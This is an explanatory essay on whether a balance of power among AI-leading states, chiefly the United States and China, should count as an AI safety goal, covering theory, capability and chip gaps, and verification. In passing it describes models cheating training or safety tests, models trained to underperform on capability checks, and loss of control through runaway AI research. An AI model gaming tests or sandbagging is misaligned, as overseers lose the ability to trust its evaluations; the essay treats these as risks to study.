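# Balance of power among states with advanced AI as a safety goal

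## What is a balance of power, and how balanced are the leading AI states?

A balance of power is a distribution of power among states in which no state can dominate the others. The phrase also refers to the policy of maintaining that distribution. Diplomats have thought in these terms for centuries, and in recent years some writers on artificial intelligence have applied the idea to states with advanced AI. Advanced AI here means AI that can substantially change a state's military or economic power, including today's strongest systems and anything more capable. These writers think the world is safer if no state gains an overwhelming lead in the technology, and that AI safety should include the goal of keeping a balance among the leading states, which for now are the United States and China. Other writers would prefer that one state or alliance gain a decisive lead, or want states to remove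 advanced AI from their competition through common control or a joint halt.

### The theory

Hans Morgenthau, in his textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948), listed four uses of "balance of power": a policy aimed at some state of affairs, an actual state of affairs, a roughly equal distribution of power, and any distribution of power at all. Distinguishing the policy from the state of affairs is useful because a government can pursue a balance and fail to get one, and a balance can also arise unintentionally.

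Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) tries to explain how balances of power form without anyone intending them. Waltz starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can protect them from one another, so a state that wants to survive must protect itself. When one state grows much stronger, the others therefore have reason to counter it by building up their own strength or forming alliances. With AI, building up means buying chips, building data centres and training models, and an alliance would mean pooling these resources. Waltz thought this pressure repeatedly produces balances, whatever individual governments want.

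States can also join the stronger side, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that balancing is more common, but that states balance against threats rather than strength alone. They judge the threat by how near a powerful state is, how much of its strength it could use to attack, and how aggressive it seems. On this account, a large American lead in AI would alarm China far more than Britain.

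The number of great powers also matters. Waltz thought a system of two was more stable than a system of several, because each knows whom to watch, neither can rely on somebody else to check its rival, and they are less likely to misjudge each other's strength, a classic route to war. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), agrees about two-power systems but is more pessimistic about what states want. He argues that because no state can know how much power will be enough, a great power keeps seeking more until it dominates or something stops it. Waltz, by contrast, thought a sensible state should stop at roughly a balance. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to make balance a goal, because if Mearsheimer is right, no leading state will choose a balance while a better position is within reach.

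Even states that want only safety can end up in a race, because the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence, and when nobody can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. With AI, the two seem hard to tell apart, since a data centre that serves a chatbot can also serve an army. Katzke and Futerman (2024), however, argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that even a project to build superintelligence would be clearly distinguishable from civilian AI. That may be true if a government ran the project in isolation, but in late 2026 the strongest known systems are commercial products.

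### Parity and mutual vulnerability

Two states have parity when their power is roughly equal. A balance can exist without parity, as with the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals. The American arsenal is much larger, but the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington think tank, expected both governments to have the resources, for the foreseeable future, to keep each other's societies vulnerable to nuclear mass destruction. This is called mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side can badly hurt the other regardless of the gap in their strength.

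*PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (Kaufman and Waidelich, 2023) surveyed what Chinese strategists, including military ones, wrote on strategic deterrence between 2017 and 2022. They describe China's relationship with the United States as "asymmetric strategic stability". Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or by a sudden build-up. It is asymmetric when the sides are unequal in strength but neither can prevent the other's retaliatory nuclear strike. Most of the strategists thought that China, as a "medium" nuclear power, did not need to match the United States.

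However, they attached the condition that the stronger side must not undermine the weaker side's ability to strike back. If it does, the weaker side must build up to compensate. Many of them believed that the United States was already breaking this condition. Their worries included missile defence, conventional precision weapons, and cyber and space capabilities that could disable China's deterrent without a nuclear explosion.

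Some analysts doubt that China's aims are so modest. *Advantage Over Parity*, an assessment from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that there is little reason to expect China to be satisfied even with parity. It cites the Pentagon's forecast that China will have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, up from more than 500 in 2023. But a government would build warheads whether it feared for its ability to retaliate or wanted superiority, so the build-up fits both readings. The writings that Kaufman and Waidelich collected are good evidence of how Chinese specialists reason, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government will do.

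A gap in AI would not by itself end the balance of power. The United States could have a clear preponderance in AI, with far better models and far more chips, and China would still not be at its mercy as long as Chinese missiles could get through. AI would end the balance if it let one side block or destroy the other's means of retaliation.

### The lead that would end a balance

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" among writers on AI, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others. In the usual account, a state might gain this lead through superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The superintelligence would come from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this mechanism in 1965,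 arguing that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on.

Katzke and Futerman, who write slightly more narrowly of a decisive *military* advantage, give two conditions for gaining one. First, the leap in military capability would have to be extremely fast or discontinuous. If it were gradual, other states would keep rough parity through their own projects, and would have time to see what was coming and interfere. Second, AI would have to undermine existing deterrents so much that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. They borrow these conditions from advocates of an American race to superintelligence to show that the race is dangerous on its own assumptions, and do not argue that the conditions will hold.

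Nobody knows whether the leap would be fast. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that many leaders of the main AI companies think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if present trends hold, but that other researchers are more sceptical. This uncertainty makes today's balance hard to measure, because a gap between two countries that could be harmless if the leap is slow could be fatal if it is fast.

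### How far apart are the best models?

The most direct long-run measure of the gap between American and Chinese AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds the index by combining several dozen benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. From 2023 on, every model at the top of the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, in data that runs to the end of 2025.

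For 2026 the best direct evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. In the spring CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to then, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model $i$ is a student with an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ is a question with a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

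$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and got an ability score for each model. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out close to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On CAISI's scale 200 points mean three times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model had more than twelve times the odds.

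DeepSeek's own report had put the model level with American models only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to a set in advance and included some that are not public. The gap is very small in competition mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers everywhere have reasons to raise their scores on familiar tests. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on a later Chinese model, many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, but Epoch, a private group that uses different tests, found nearly the same lag for the preceding years.

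The lag looked shorter by the summer. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was similar overall to an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks it was similar to an American model from February 2026, a lag of about four months. In July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. It entered the testing firm Artificial Analysis's worldwide ranking in third place and was ninth by September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

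Even at its height, Kimi K3 was uneven. British and American government testers found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On a test of writing exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into an attack, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2% (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare raw ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get.

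Two news reports from the autumn conflicted on how far the US leads China in AI. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate that China was up to nine months behind, with the best American model scoring 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scoring 47.

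Both can be accurate. The 3% is the difference between scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where the leaders already score so high that they have little room to differ. The November figures came after the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Artificial Analysis changed its method, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse. A single release can change the apparent gap by months, and scores on Epoch's scale also moved sharply. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.2's predecessor 166 points in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.2 174 points in November.

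Political estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary more than direct measurements do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) contrasts Stanford University's AI Index, according to which Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage, with the view of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that the United States led by six to nine months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China three to twelve months behind, according to the Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Most direct measurements in months fall between four and nine. Seven months is a reasonable single estimate for late 2026, but it covers only models that testers can access. Rankings usually omit companies' unreleased systems, and in June, Axios notes, the Trump administration was still debating how best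 to release two of Anthropic's most powerful models.

### What is a lag of a few months worth?

People often quote a smaller number, four months, which is how far the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models on Epoch AI's index, on average, since January 2026. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, people often use this figure as a proxy for the gap between the United States and China. The proxy is imperfect because it excludes closed Chinese models, such as some of Alibaba's, and because a strong American open-weight model would shrink it without any change in China. The gap also varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, further behind than the general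 average.

The four months convert into points easily enough. Epoch AI puts the rise of the frontier since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Taking a round 15, four months are worth

$$15 \times \tfrac{4}{12} = 5 \text{ points},$$

a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, and GPT-5. The gap that Epoch actually measured was 8 points, about what separates GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. A likely reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. The lag counts back to the first closed model that reached the open model's level, and that model may have overshot it by several points on the day it came out. So a lag in months can make a gap look smaller than it is.

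Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. When the pace doubles, a country that stays four months behind ends up twice as many points behind.

A lead in index points also doesn't directly measure a lead in power. Suppose power depends on something that compounds, such as the amount of useful research a country's AI systems can do, and that this amount doubles every $T$ months. A leader that is $L$ months ahead then has $2^{L/T}$ times as much of it as the follower. With a lag of seven months, the leader has 1.5 times as much if the doubling time is a year, 3.4 times as much if it is four months, and 128 times as much if it is one month. These doubling times are only illustrations, but they show why people who agree about the lag can disagree completely about the danger. In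 an intelligence explosion, $T$ would shrink as the systems improved, and it would shrink for the leader first. If AI spreads through factories and armies as slowly as electricity did, a seven-month lead will make little difference.

The lag also depends on how easily the follower can copy the leader. One cheap way to stay close is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on it. If the agencies are right, China stays close partly through access that American companies can restrict and have begun restricting.

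### Chips and electricity

The United States and China are furthest apart in computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Segal puts their shares of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025 at about 75% and 15%. The United States leads by five or seven to one on these measures, a much wider gap than any in the model rankings. The chips also differ in quality. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) for running models in a low-precision format, and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50. Bogaart and colleagues find that new capacity is doubling every nine months, so today's shares depend heavily on who got the most recent chips, and a few quarters of different export rules could change them.

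Counts of chips by country don't show who is using them. Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia, though the US Department of Commerce recently restricted this practice. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai delayed releases as a result. Smuggling also distorts the counts. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that 3 billion dollars' worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. The totals also combine chips that train new models with chips that answer customers' questions. Still, it would take an enormous amount of hidden computing power to bring the seven-to-one ratio close to parity.

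China does, however, generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, and people often cite this as the advantage that will win the race. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks it matters little because industry takes almost two-thirds of Chinese consumption, China has less electricity per person than the United States, and no amount of power makes up for missing chips and memory. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips. Qian's argument is convincing about whether China could overtake the United States during a temporary American slowdown, which is the question it addresses. It is less secure over a decade, because if Huawei closed the chip gap, electricity could become the scarce input and China's larger supply would matter more.

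Talent figures can also change over time. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers. Qian responds with figures on where they work. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, which is an American strength as long as they stay.

### Use in the economy and the armed forces

Katzke and Futerman accept that, if AI falls short of superintelligence, a state might gain its advantage by spreading AI through its economy rather than by leading in its development. Chinese companies compete hard on adoption. According to Huxiu's account of the Washington report, Chinese models have entered manufacturing, energy and car-making, and cost as little as a seventeenth of comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. CAISI found a smaller cost difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro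 was cheaper than the one American model of similar ability and price on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Prices and user numbers don't show whether the factories and offices that adopt AI produce more because of it, which is what a state would most like to know. They also don't separate influence abroad from economic and military strength. Foreign firms that build on Chinese models may come to depend on them, which would give China some leverage abroad but add nothing directly to its output or the strength of its army.

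Military adoption is the indicator closest to the theory, but it has the poorest evidence. Huxiu reports that the think tank judged Chinese models good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but held that energy demands and slow response times had so far kept them from wide deployment. Segal notes that the US military used Anthropic's Claude to support its operations in Iran. One known case of use and one outside judgement are not enough to compare the two militaries. Armed forces keep their use of AI secret, and evidence that they use a model does not prove that it improves or speeds up their decisions.

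### Companies hold most of the capability

All of these indicators attribute a country's AI to the state, although the state does not own most of it. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than 109 billion dollars in 2024, against roughly 3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies own the models, employ the people who understand them, and may refuse government requests. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, even as American forces were relying on its model in Iran. The American government can evidently draw on the country's lead in AI, but it has to bargain with companies over the terms.

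China's AI capability is also held by companies. According to CAISI, Z.ai, for example, was founded by researchers from Tsinghua University and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Beijing's "military-civil fusion" programme is meant to speed the flow of technology from such firms to the army. China may therefore turn its smaller stock of AI into state power more readily than the United States does, but the programme is only a statement of intent, and Qian warns against mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements.

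Open weights also make the balance harder to measure. Once Chinese companies such as Z.ai or Moonshot publish a model, the Pentagon can study and run it as freely as the Chinese army can, so the release does little for China's *relative* strength, even if the model ranks highly. The strongest American models are closed, so a Chinese user who wants their abilities has to rent, steal or distil them.

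## Why might a balance among AI states count as a safety goal?

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and the gap in chips is much wider. Whether anyone should try to keep such gaps small is a separate question. People who think so reason roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A state with that advantage would be dangerous to all the others, whichever state it was.
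3. Fear that a rival is about to gain the advantage could lead a state to start a war.
4. So preventing any state from gaining it would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and data company founder Alexandr Wang make a version of each claim.

The danger of unchecked power and the fear of war are separate reasons to want a balance. Someone who would trust the United States with a decisive advantage can still worry that China would attack to prevent it. The advantage doesn't have to be real for this to happen, because China might bomb data centres if it wrongly expected an American superintelligence to disarm it. So a sceptic about superintelligence also has some reason to care about the balance, or at least about how a lead looks to other states.

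### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

This is the most disputed of the claims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" accept the claim and expect an intelligence explosion in which even a small lead would keep growing. The leader would then use its lead to develop weapons, such as missile defences that stop a nuclear strike or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation.

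This view assumes that the leader would keep control of its superintelligence. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect equally fast progress but think humans will probably lose control, in which case the advantage would belong to the AI rather than to any state. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of the work people now do, but not to produce weapons that let one country defeat all the others.

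Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to fear those weapons, perhaps because its AI could locate every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher. Only the monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. They also point out that even if a superintelligence designed a complete missile defence, the country would still have to build it, at a speed that may depend on its existing industry. The delay would give rivals time to respond or panic.

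Being first with a technology has often mattered less than using it well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz cites the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918 and at first valued for planes that could spot for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) considered two futures for military AI. If armies use much the same algorithms as private companies, military AI should spread quickly, and early adopters will struggle to stay ahead. If the best military AI comes from defence research, or if computing power becomes too expensive for all but the richest, the leaders could extend their lead.

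Horowitz wrote about narrow AI, systems that do one specific task, so his article isn't enough to determine what superintelligence would do. But each of the futures he described has partly come about. Developers in other countries match the best models within months, while most of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States.

### Unchecked power and the fear of it

The claim that any state with a decisive advantage would be dangerous depends on what the state could do, whatever it now intends. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and that a state with a strategic monopoly could reshape world affairs as it liked. No outside power could stop such a state, and its own citizens might not be able to either, because whoever controls a largely AI-based military has de facto control of the country, as Aarne and Petrie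 (2025) observe in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A state that was a democracy when it gained its advantage might therefore not remain one.

Some advocates of an American lead don't accept this. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits. But China would have to trust the United States to keep its promise, because nobody could enforce it if the American advantage were truly decisive.

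The fear of war has some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that people take preventive attack seriously when a rival is about to gain a powerful weapon, but neither attack happened, so governments can also decide against it.

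Even if all of this is right, a balance is a good goal only if the method of preventing a lead does less harm than the lead would. Bombing a data centre or giving every government the same dangerous model would prevent a lead, but either could do more harm than the lead itself.

### An end, a means or a way to buy time

It is hard to find a writer on AI who clearly values a balance for its own sake. Such a writer would object to a dominant state even if it were certain to keep the peace and leave everyone alone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, comes fairly close, although he is concerned more with companies and individuals than with states. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he discusses a "polytheistic" future, in which many groups build many AIs so that none becomes far more powerful than the rest. He is drawn to it because he distrusts any small group with that much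 power, so he too values balance as a means to an end. His experience of trying to keep Ethereum decentralised made him worry that such a world would be unstable.

There is little difference between valuing a balance of power for itself and valuing it for the sake of freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. If the same is true of states, a country at a rival's mercy has already lost some freedom, even if the rival never acts. For the great powers, a balance of power would then be the same thing as this kind of freedom, not just a means to it.

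In their report for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie treat a balance of power as a means to strategic stability. They compare two kinds of assurance that states could give each other. Under a balance of power guarantee, states promise that AI will not significantly change the distribution of power among them. Under a sovereignty guarantee, a state promises only that its AI will not threaten other states' independence, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents, and it can still pull ahead in other ways. A sovereignty guarantee could not substitute for a balance of power guarantee if balance were their final aim.

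Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which would let them keep most of the benefits of their lead. A lagging state has a good reason to refuse, because a guarantee might cover only the dangerous technologies people can foresee, such as advanced missile defence, and someone might invent a weapon years later that it doesn't cover. By then the lagging state would be far behind in technology and wealth and have little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore think lagging states may press for a balance early, while they still have leverage. This argument seems to deserve more weight than the usual appeals to fairness, because it rests on the need for insurance against inventions that nobody can yet foresee.

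Hendrycks and colleagues want a balance mainly to gain time. In what they call the Multipolar Strategy, great powers deter one another from seeking a monopoly by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They hope the resulting stalemate will postpone superintelligence and give states a reason to open their AI projects to inspection, but they write that it is "not meant to persist for decades". They advise states to compete hard and don't ask for parity. They want chip factories outside Taiwan partly because a Chinese invasion of the island could give China a decisive lead.

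Horowitz doesn't belong in any of these groups. He uses "balance of power" to describe how strong countries are relative to each other, and he thinks the risk for the United States is taking its military superiority for granted.

If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, anyone who wanted a balance only to buy time for that research would no longer need it. Aarne and Petrie would still see a need for one, because they think the incentive to attack a rival first could remain even if an agreement had fully solved loss of control. Part of Hendrycks and colleagues' case would also still hold, since they think a superintelligence under one state's firm control would threaten its rivals' survival too.

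### Which harms does a balance address?

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, list four ways AI could endanger international security: malicuse use, loss of control, unsafe weaponization, and threats to the balance of power and strategic stability. The list is a useful start, but we can't use it to judge balance as a goal, because it already counts the loss of balance as a risk. That loss is bad because it could lead to great-power war or to domination by one state. Unsafe weapons matter mostly because they could start a war or escape control. That leaves four harms: great-power war, domination by one state, loss of control (AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct), and misuse by small groups such as terrorists.

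A balance of power addresses domination most directly, since by definition no great power in it can dominate another. It offers much less protection to a small country between two great powers, and none to people whose own government uses AI to oppress them.

A balance removes one motive for war, the fear of soon being helpless, but other causes remain. Hendrycks and colleagues worry, for example, that large numbers of autonomous drones could stray towards disputed borders or misread a signal, and that fighting could escalate before any human could intervene. States might also start a war while trying to keep the balance, if one sabotaged another's data centres and the other treated this as an act of war.

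Loss of control is largely a separate problem. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways it could happen. Society could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that people can no longer take them back. A single person could deliberately release a dangerous AI agent. Or a state could lose control of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think an all-out recursion would likely lead to loss of control.

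Even people who favour a standoff between great powers propose deterrence against only one of three routes to loss of control, which is runaway recursion. For agents that somebody releases, they propose keeping dangerous AI and chips out of the wrong hands. For the gradual loss of authority, they propose better forecasting and legal duties for AI systems.

A balance among states does not directly prevent misuse by small groups, and some ways of creating one would make it worse. Deterrence works on governments that have something to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rogue actors are less predictable, so states have to limit those actors' capabilities. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with fairly limited expertise that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. AI could give a similar group expert help. If governments kept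 the balance by letting capable models spread freely, the models that helped a lagging state catch up would also be available to such groups. States could maintain a balance among themselves while strictly limiting everyone else, as they did with nuclear weapons, but they would have to agree on those limits separately.

### Three tests of a usable goal

A safety goal should be useful to policymakers as well as desirable. That means pursuing it should reduce harm, people should be able to observe progress towards it, and it should still apply after fast technical change.

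Whether pursuing a balance reduces harm depends on the method. Two states can become more equal because the follower speeds up or because the leader slows down. The resulting distribution of power might be the same, but speeding up the follower means there is more powerful AI in the world and less time to make it safe. Someone who wants a balance to buy time should therefore much prefer slowing the leader to helping the follower, and should prefer to slow both.

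Progress toward a balance is partly observable. According to Aarne and Petrie, it would be relatively feasible to check limits on inputs to AI, such as the size of a model or the computation used to train it. States could check a limit on the total computing power in data centres by tracking the supply of chips. Limits on the finished model's abilities would be much harder to check, because a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests. Petrie and colleagues call detecting such underperformance a very difficult open problem. Even if two countries had equally able models, the one with more chips could run more copies.

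Fast technical change creates the most trouble for the limits that are easiest to check. As algorithms improve, developers get more from the same computation, and they don't all improve at the same rate. Suppose two states accept the same cap on training, and that the efficiency of their algorithms doubles every $d_1$ and $d_2$ months. After $t$ months, the ratio of what they can get from the same computation is

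$$2^{\,t/d_1 - t/d_2}.$$

If two states are under the same cap, and one doubles its efficiency every six months while the other takes twelve, the faster one will get four times as much out of the cap after two years. These doubling times are invented, but a gap could open even if both states obeyed the agreement. Aarne and Petrie add that the state with more computing power could use it to run AI research assistants that find better algorithms, which would widen the gap further.

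Ensuring that no state can disarm another would address what states really fear more directly, and this goal would remain relevant through any change in algorithms or chips. But to confirm that nobody was working on an unforeseen way to disarm a nuclear power, inspectors might in the long run have to monitor a country's entire research system, which Aarne and Petrie consider extremely challenging. Limits that inspectors can observe would need frequent revision to stay relevant. This is a serious weakness of balance as a goal, but work on AI safety has a similar problem. Nobody has a dependable measure of whether an advanced AI system is safe, and people still reasonably try to build safe ones.

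### Statecraft or safety?

Critics can object that a balance of power is a goal of statecraft and has little to do with safety, since two balanced states can both build unsafe systems. This objection partly depends on how "AI safety" is defined. A balance of power isn't a safety goal if the term means making AI systems behave as people intend. But the term can also mean preventing catastrophes that AI could cause, including war and domination, and a policy that prevents those would then serve safety.

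The rest of the objection is substantive. Suppose each of $n$ states builds a superintelligence and has an independent probability $p$ of losing control of it. The probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each state has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the total risk is 10% with one state, 19% with two and 41% with five. These figures assume that failures are independent, but developers use similar methods, so the true increase would probably be smaller. The total also changes if rivalry makes each state more or less careful. If a single loss of control is enough for catastrophe, a balance of power among the states doesn't help once one occurs.

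Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call "global Russian roulette". They write that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million, whereas a government afraid of falling behind in AI might accept a risk above one in ten.

Defenders of balance reply that safety work needs time and peace. Peace matters partly because states at peace can warn each other. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that catches one of its models making a sophisticated attempt to cheat its training or its safety tests. The state might want to tell its rivals so that they take more care, but the rivals could suspect a trick to slow them down. Verification would make the warning easier to believe, but it is hard to arrange between countries close to war.

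The claim about time is weaker, because equality alone doesn't slow anyone down. In the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues, the delay comes from the threat of sabotage, and in some of Aarne and Petrie's proposals it would come from limits on computing power. A balance can give governments a reason to accept the delay. No government will slow down if it expects its rival to use the pause to gain a decisive advantage, so a pause that leaves the balance roughly intact is easier to agree to. The governments would still have to use the extra time for safety work, and a balance gives them no particular reason to do that.

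## Have past balances of power prevented war and domination?

Defenders of a balance of power rely on two historical claims: that balances form and stop any state from dominating the rest, and that they keep the peace. Either could be true without the other. For example, European states fought long wars to keep Louis XIV and Napoleon from dominating the continent.

Neither claim has a settled body of research behind it. In *War and Peace*, Levy (2017) reviewed what scholars have learned about why wars happen. He saw enormous progress in some respects, but few law-like findings, little ability to predict wars and no consensus on their causes.

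### Do balances form?

If Waltz was right that anarchy repeatedly produces balances of power, they should have formed wherever independent states dealt with one another. But most of the evidence comes from modern Europe, where the theory also originated. Nine scholars led by William Wohlforth therefore tested the theory on eight older or non-European cases in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). The cases include Assyria and its neighbours, ancient India, China before its unification, the rise of Rome, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

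Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, set out the team's rules for judging these cases. A state was balancing only if it acted to check the state that might dominate the whole system. If it joined that state to fight a local enemy, it was bandwagoning. A system was hierarchical if one state dominated most of it, politically and militarily. The team looked at how states behaved as well as at the outcome, so failed attempts to balance could still count as some support for the theory.

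In case after case, one state came to dominate, contrary to the theory. The nine scholars concluded in their article that lasting hegemonies form routinely, and that balancing explains little even about periods without a hegemony. The starkest example is China, where the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. Victoria Hui, who wrote the Chinese case, stresses that an expanding state can reward some rivals for staying out of a coalition, and can bribe officials or play factions off against each other inside the states it wants to conquer.

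Kaufman and colleagues give several other reasons why balancing fails. A coalition against the strongest state protects every state it threatens, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Governments often can't tell early enough which state is the real danger, and weakening one may make it easier for another to dominate. A threatened state could copy its rival's reforms, but powerful people at home stand to lose from them and resist.

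Domination in these cases was rarely total. Rome ruled the Mediterranean but still faced the Parthian Empire and large Germanic tribes, so it never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* reviews four books on the subject and suggests that scholars might be able to save a weak version of the theory. In this version, states worry about relative power and sometimes act against a stronger rival, but a balance may not result.

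Europe fits the theory better. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied its great powers from 1495 onwards in a 2005 article. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarises the result: the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leaders. The coalitions were often slow and unreliable. Austria and Prussia supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 and turned against him only the following year. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that new powers from the edges of the European system, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered it and offset whichever state was rising at its centre.

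### Is a leading AI state more like a land power or a sea power?

At sea, by contrast, great powers seldom allied against the leading power over the last five centuries, according to Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010). When naval and commercial power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

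The United States resembles these sea powers in that its companies sell AI to customers around the world, and many governments would rather buy access to the best models than try to match them. If the old pattern holds, most rich countries will side with the United States, and China will have to balance against it largely alone, by building up its own strength.

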